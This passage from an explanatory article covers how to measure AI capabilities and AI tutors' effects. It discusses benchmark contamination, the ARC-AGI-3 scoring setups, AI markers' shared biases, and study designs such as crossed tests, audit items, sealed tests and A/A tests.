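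By this measure, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Like all methods that link results through shared tests, the estimate assumes that each benchmark stays equally hard. A model with C = 2 should score 50% on a benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2. If it has memorised some answers and scores 62%, that benchmark alone would suggest a capability of about 2.24, equivalent to an extra five months of progress. Including other benchmarks would reduce the error, unless their answers had leaked too.

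### How models differ from human test-takers

IRT needs many test-takers who are reasonably independent. There are thousands of public models, but a large number are slightly altered copies of a few originals. When test-takers come in families of equal size, a standard formula gives the approximate number of independent ones for estimating an average:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of models, m is the number in each family and ρ is the correlation between members of a family. If 3,000 models formed 30 families of 100, with a correlation of 0.5, they would give only about as much information as 59 independent ones. But the item properties in ATLAS carried over reasonably well to model families that weren't used to estimate them, so the problem isn't always this bad.

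It is also unclear what population a group of models represents, so nobody can draw a representative sample of language models the way a test developer can with ten-year-olds. For this reason, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) avoided factor analysis in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* Sixteen of the 17 models they tested came from four companies.

Memorised test items are a bigger problem with models than with people, because a model may have trained on an entire benchmark with its answers, while a child might remember only a few questions from an earlier quiz. Rephrasing the questions helps to some extent. Jung and colleagues had GPT-5 reword their questions, then edited the results by hand, so that no model could have seen those exact versions in training.

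Ho and colleagues also assume that a single ability underlies the scores, a simplification they accept isn't strictly true. Their model predicts most scores fairly well, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. An analyst who treated these gaps as errors would lose the information a buyer most needs. In the same way, a single maths score would hide the fact that a child can add fractions but not compare them.

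The single-ability model also fitted the ATLAS data acceptably, but the researchers had first removed items that correlated weakly with the total score. Items that measured some other ability would have been among the first removed. The good fit therefore shows that the remaining items measure something in common, but not that the benchmark covers everything it is supposed to.

A test can even measure different things in models and in people. Jung and colleagues gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The models' answers were fairly stable when only the wording changed, but much less stable when the answer options appeared in reverse order. Yet the scores correlated with each other roughly as they do in people, which would normally count as evidence of validity.

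The researchers then tested the models' behaviour by having them write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and give advice on moral dilemmas. None of the questionnaires predicted this behaviour. For sexism and racism, some correlations were negative, meaning that models with less prejudiced answers tended to behave in a more prejudiced way. With only 17 related models, the exact correlations are unreliable, but the results are good reason not to assume that a questionnaire validated on people works for AI. A model can learn to reject sexist statements without changing how it writes letters, just as a child can recite the rule for adding fractions without being able to use it.

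### One model, 70.3% and 100%

A model's score depends on the test conditions, even when the test is sound and there is no AI judge. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The games determine whether the player has solved a level. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 100% in one setup and 70.3% in another.

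ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups for an earlier version of the model. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other setup uses an adapter for OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

The choice of setup also affects the ranking. In the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, ahead of Astra at 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8%. With an adapter, Argon scored 97.5%. Comparing Argon's adapter score with Astra's standard score would put Argon well ahead, although Astra did better in both setups. Mowshowitz reports that Astra and Fable are level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues.

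OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had drawn attention to the effect in July. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also found a large gap.

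Neither figure is the only correct one, because they suit different purposes. The 100% matters more to a business that will run Astra with its reasoning preserved. The standard setup is better for comparisons because it treats every company's model the same way, but it also rewards skill at taking notes. Whether that skill is part of the ability being measured or an irrelevant difficulty depends on how one defines the ability.

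The setup also changes how much progress there seems to be. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. By November, version 6.2 had gained 7.6 percentage points in the standard setup but only 0.1 with the adapter, where the score had reached its maximum.

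## Which study designs separate learning from the test's own effects?

A school choosing between two AI tutors could measure how much better each one looks on its own test than on the other's. It randomly assigns some children to tutor A and some to tutor B for two weeks of fractions, while a third group continues its usual lessons. Each tutor then writes a test, and every child takes both. Half the children start with A's test and half with B's. Statisticians call this a crossed design because it combines every tutor with every test.

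Suppose the tutors' pupils finish ahead of the usual-lessons group by these amounts, in SD:

| | Test written by A | Test written by B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils of tutor A | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.475 |
| Pupils of tutor B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.425 |

If the school had used only A's test, it would have concluded that A's pupils gained twice as much as B's. On B's test, B's pupils are ahead. The average advantage of being tested by one's own tutor is

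((0.60 − 0.35) + (0.55 − 0.30))/2 = 0.25 SD

The design measures this advantage quite precisely because it compares each child's scores on the two tests. With 100 children per group and a correlation of 0.7 between the tests, the standard error is about 0.055 SD, compared with about 0.14 SD for one group's lead over another on a single test. A school may therefore have too few pupils to show which tutor teaches better, but enough to show that each test favours pupils taught by the tutor that wrote it.

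But 0.25 is only the average of the two tests' advantages, and different pairs of advantages fit the table exactly. If each test favours its author's pupils by 0.25, tutor A is really better by 0.05. If A's test favours A's pupils by 0.40 and B's test favours B's pupils by 0.10, tutor B is really better by 0.10.

### Different topics or familiar wording?

The advantage could also arise without a single unfair question. Suppose tutor A spent most of its time on adding fractions and tutor B on comparing them. On adding, A's pupils are ahead of the usual-lessons group by 0.725 SD and B's by 0.175. On comparing, A's pupils are ahead by 0.225 and B's by 0.675. Three quarters of A's test is adding, and three quarters of B's is comparing. If the lead on a test is the average of the leads on its items, A's pupils will lead by

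0.75 × 0.725 + 0.25 × 0.225 = 0.60

on A's test, and the other three figures in the table come out exactly right too. In this case the children have earned every mark, and the two tests simply measure different parts of the subject.

To find out which explanation is right, the school can sort the questions by topic. If A's pupils do equally well on A's and B's addition questions, the tests differ in content. If they do much better on A's addition questions, and B's pupils don't, the wording or format of A's questions is probably helping them. Better still, before the lessons, the school can give both tutors the same blueprint for how much of the teaching and the test each topic should take up.

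A third test, written by people who have seen the blueprint but not the lessons, would help show which tutor is better. Suppose A's pupils lead the usual-lessons group by 0.25 SD on this test and B's pupils lead it by 0.20 SD. Tutor A then seems slightly better, which fits the explanation that each AI-written test favours its author's pupils by 0.25 SD.

Both groups' leads are still 0.10 smaller on the outside test than on the rival tutor's test. The outside test may be under-aligned, or the two AI-written tests may share patterns that both tutors' pupils have got used to. The crossed comparison can't detect shared patterns, for the same reason that the leakage score can't detect a bias shared by two AI judges. The outside test wouldn't reveal them either if a chatbot drafted its questions.

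### Is a second AI an independent examiner?

Having a model from another company write the third test or mark the answers would be cheaper, but the two models are independent examiners only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two AI markers wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect explanations. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept an incorrect explanation only 1% of the time, so their agreement is reassuring. If the same phrases lead both to make mistakes, that figure can rise as high as 10%, at which point the second marker adds nothing.

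Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found good reason to worry about shared mistakes. They had 16 language models read transcripts of mathematics lessons from American fourth- and fifth-grade classrooms and rate aspects of the teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with students' errors. They compared these ratings with those of trained experts who had watched the lessons on video, and with value-added measures, which estimate how much a teacher's students learned in a year after allowing for their earlier achievement and other differences.

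The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the experts'. Models that agreed better with the experts weren't better at picking out the classes that learned more, and the ratings were often negatively related to learning. Hardy and Kim tried combining models by counting only the lessons on which three models agreed, and by giving more weight to models that did well on a test of teaching knowledge. Neither helped, and both often made the match with student learning worse. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only about 15% of the error, so switching to another model would probably not have fixed it.

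The study is indirect evidence about tutors, because the models rated teachers rather than children's answers. Value-added measures are noisy, and even experts' ratings of short stretches of teaching are only weakly related to them. The models all read the same transcripts while the experts watched videos, which may explain some of the models' agreement with each other. Still, the results are a strong argument against treating agreement between AI examiners as proof that they are right.

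A company can test its own examiners by writing 50 wrong explanations that use the tutor's most common phrases and counting how many both models mark as correct.

### How much depends on the writer and the marker?

Generalizability theory divides the variation in scores among its sources. In a test of fractions, these include differences between learners, items, markers and test-writers. They also include combinations, such as a child who does unusually well on one writer's questions. The result is a coefficient between 0 and 1, which shows how well the ranking of learners would hold up with other items, markers and writers:

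G = L / (L + LW/w + LI/i + LM/m + R/(i × m))

L is the variance between learners, which is what the test is supposed to measure. LW, LI and LM are the variances that arise because learners' relative standing changes with the writer, the item and the marker. R is the remaining variance, and w, i and m are the numbers of writers, items and markers. Peh and colleagues give the version for learners, items and markers, and the writer term extends it in the same way.

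Suppose L is 1, LW is 0.3, LI is 1, LM is 0.1 and R is 2. Some possible designs are:

| Design | G |
|---|---|
| One writer, 20 items, one marker | 0.65 |
| One writer, 40 items, one marker | 0.68 |
| Two writers with 10 items each, one marker | 0.71 |
| Two writers with 10 items each, two markers | 0.77 |

Here, adding a second writer helps more than doubling the length of the test. But if the tutor is the only writer and marker, the analyst can't separate LW and LM from L, and the reliability appears to be (1 + 0.3 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.1), or 0.90. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain that which conditions should count as error depends on how people will use the scores. The 0.90 is a fair estimate of how consistently this tutor would rank the children if it tested them again, but a parent can't use it to judge whether another examiner would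 agree.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows the same problem with simulated ratings of 120 short texts by learners of English. Repeated ratings from one model using one prompt agreed at 0.93, but the coefficient for generalising from a single rating to other models and prompts was 0.74. Asking the same model five times raised this coefficient to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two prompts each raised it to 0.88.

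Evidence from real essays also suggests that the marker matters a lot. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian data, differences between essays on the same topic made up 57% of the variation in AI marks. Differences in severity between models made up 17%, and disagreements between models about particular essays another 14%. Differences between repeated marks from the same model made up only 8%. Human markers may do somewhat better. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.81 for human markers and 0.71 for AI, with two tasks and two markers in each case.

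*Generalizability Theory for Randomly Parallel Testing* (Lee, Kim and Shin, 2026) extends the theory to tests in which every child gets different AI-written questions.

A high coefficient doesn't rule out a bias that all the examiners share. Kishore simulated AI ratings that were all biased toward longer texts, and none of the usual checks revealed the bias. The combined AI ratings still correlated at 0.88 with the average human rating. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between AI and human ratings with text length. Lee and Harris point out that bias can reduce validity while leaving reliability unchanged or even increasing it. If familiarity with the tutor's style helps all its pupils, an analysis that pools them with untaught children will treat this advantage as a real difference between learners.

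### Audit items inside the test

A separate outside test isn't always practical. Children may not try as hard on a test that doesn't count, and its scores are usually on a different scale. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, proposed instead placing audit items, questions less vulnerable to test preparation, inside the main test. A gap between performance on the audit items and on the ordinary questions can reveal inflated scores.

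Content audit items cover important material that the test usually leaves out, such as whether 1/8 is larger than 1/6 on a quiz that otherwise covers only addition. Style audit items cover the usual material in an unfamiliar form, such as adding lengths of ribbon when the tutor always uses pizza. Including both lets evaluators tell whether the lessons were too narrow or the children had learned to recognise the tutor's questions.

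Koretz and Béguin describe five designs, which differ mainly in when the audit items appear:

- The same audit items are in the test from the start. Analysts know how hard they were before any coaching, but teachers can get to know them, and nobody yet knows which habits they should check for.
- Several sets are in the first test and then take turns. This makes them harder to coach, but takes more questions and more testing time.
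- Audit items join the test later, once its predictable features are clear. They can then target those features, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without coaching.
- Some items are there from the start and others join later, if the test has room for both.
- Items join later, and students elsewhere who are not under pressure from the test also take them. Their answers supply the missing comparison, provided they try equally hard and have a similar curriculum.

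A randomised trial of a tutor can avoid much of this difficulty, because its untaught group shows how large the gap between scores on the audit items and on the tutor's ordinary questions would be without the tutor. Suppose untaught children score 5 percentage points lower on the audit items than on the ordinary questions, and taught children score 15 points lower. The extra 10 points are a sign of narrow or coached learning. Anchor items can't replace the audit items, because coaching may have made the anchors easier too.

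Results from schools are encouraging but mixed. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials, all with mathematics tests already known to have inflated scores. The gap between scores on ordinary and audit items was related to factors previously linked to test preparation, such as whether a student had just missed the "proficient" level the year before. But several comparisons showed no such relationship, so a small gap is weak evidence that scores are not inflated.

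The main drawback of audit items may be political. Koretz and Béguin point out that these items can only leave the reported gains unchanged or reduce them. They suggest that an independent organisation with no stake in higher scores may have to be involved. A company selling a tutor has such a stake, which gives it a reason to leave audit items out.

### Sealed, delayed and transfer tests

Test writers finish a sealed test and lock it away before teaching starts, so they can't base questions on the lessons or pick ones on which the tutor's pupils turned out to improve. The tutor must not be able to read the test either, or it could tailor its lessons to it.

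Sealing can also show how much access to the lessons raises the lead measured by a tutor's test. Suppose the tutor writes one quiz from the blueprint before teaching and another afterwards with the lessons in its prompt. If the taught children lead by 0.45 SD on the sealed quiz and 0.60 SD on the later one, the later quiz adds 0.15 SD. Some of that may be legitimate, because the later quiz can skip a topic that the class never reached. The comparison also misses the model's permanent habits, because a model that tends to write pizza problems will probably put them in both quizzes. The drawbacks of sealing are that the test can't be adjusted if the teaching plan changes and that its questions are no longer secret once children have taken it.

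A delayed test can reveal when a lead came from remembering last week's phrases. But the test can still closely match the lessons, as it did in the interleaving trial. A delay also means losing pupils who move away or miss the second test, and the school may teach fractions to everyone in the meantime.

Transfer tests, which use unfamiliar problems, are the most direct check on whether children can apply what they learned. They need large samples because effects on them tend to be small. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d SD, a trial needs roughly 16/d² children in each group. That is 100 children for an effect of 0.4 SD and 1,600 for 0.1 SD, or more if the trial randomises whole classes. A school with 100 children in each group shouldn't take a non-significant transfer result as a sign that nothing transferred.

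### Human markers and fixed versions

If an AI marks the answers, teachers can mark a random sample of them without seeing the AI's marks or knowing which group each child was in. The marking artifact is

(AI mark − teacher mark for taught children) − (AI mark − teacher mark for untaught children)

Suppose the AI marks taught children's scripts 1.2 marks higher than teachers do, on average, and untaught children's scripts 0.4 marks higher. Then 0.8 marks of the taught group's lead come from the AI's marking. If the difference between the AI's mark and the teacher's has an SD of 2 marks, having both the AI and teachers mark 100 scripts from each group would give an estimate of this bias with a standard error of about 0.28 marks.

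Blind marking takes teachers' time, and the blinding is imperfect because an answer about "trading slices" shows which group the child was in. A human-marked sample can correct the average mark but not every individual mark. In Sunkavalli's data, the strictest of the cheaper models still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark after a correction based on 100 human-marked essays.

Using one fixed version of the model for the whole trial prevents an update from looking like learning, but the company may not be able to guarantee this. One model in Sunkavalli's study became unavailable after it had marked the Brazilian essays but before it could mark the American ones. Kishore recommends keeping the raw output and, where possible, using models with published weights, which researchers can store and run themselves. However, a fixed version may no longer match the product on sale by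 the time the results appear.

### What if two identical tutors get different results?

An A/A test randomly divides learners between two identical versions of a system, so any difference between the groups is due to chance or a fault in the system or the analysis. This is particularly useful for adaptive systems, which keep updating their estimates of learners' ability and the questions' difficulty. After a run of lucky answers early on, one version could rate a question as easier than the other version does and give it to different learners, and the two versions could then become less alike.

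*Assessing Reliability in AI-Powered Learning Systems with A/A Tests* (2025) describes an experiment on a large online arithmetic platform. The researchers launched two identical sets of questions for a new game at the same time and randomly gave each player one set. Estimates of question difficulty and player ability were stable across the two sets. This is good evidence that the platform's calculations were repeatable, but not that children learned from the game.

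A company can learn little about its false alarm rate from one A/A test, because even a sound analysis finds a significant difference in 5% of such tests. If the company runs 20, it should expect about one false alarm. Four or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, and would suggest that its margins of error are too small. However, an A/A test can't detect the effect of familiarity with the tutor's style, because both groups have the same tutor and so get the same advantage.

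### A small evaluation and a large one

A single school with 200 pupils could do the following:

1. Randomly assign half the pupils to the tutor and half to their usual lessons.
2. Before the lessons, have a teacher who won't see them write and seal a 20-item test from an agreed blueprint, without using AI.
3. Give both groups this test and the tutor's own quiz, with no AI help, and keep the tutor's version fixed.
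4. Have teachers mark all the written explanations without knowing who had the tutor.

If the taught group leads on both tests, the tutor's own wording and marking can't explain the whole result. The remaining possible artifact is the outside teacher's choice of questions, since a few may happen to resemble the lessons and there is no second outside writer to compare with. The trial is also too small to reliably detect effects much below 0.4 SD.

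A large trial could randomly assign whole schools to tutor A, tutor B or ordinary lessons. Each tutor would write a test, as would at least two teams of people who had not seen the lessons. To limit testing time, each child could take a random part of every test. The tests would be sealed and include audit items, and the children would answer new transfer questions three months later. Teachers would mark a sample of the answers blind. Each tutor could also run as two separate copies, which adds an A/A test without needing more children. This would be expensive. Sims and colleagues put the average cost of a trial funded by England's Education Endowment Foundation at about £500,000, even without most of these features.

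The large trial would still not rule out an advantage that the tutored children have on every test, such as extra practice at answering short questions on a screen. Comparing the tests wouldn't reveal this advantage, just as with an artifact that is the same on every item. Giving the comparison group equally frequent quizzes on another subject would remove most of the difference in quiz practice. The quizzes wouldn't help if the tutored children tried harder on all the tests because they knew someone was evaluating their new tutor.
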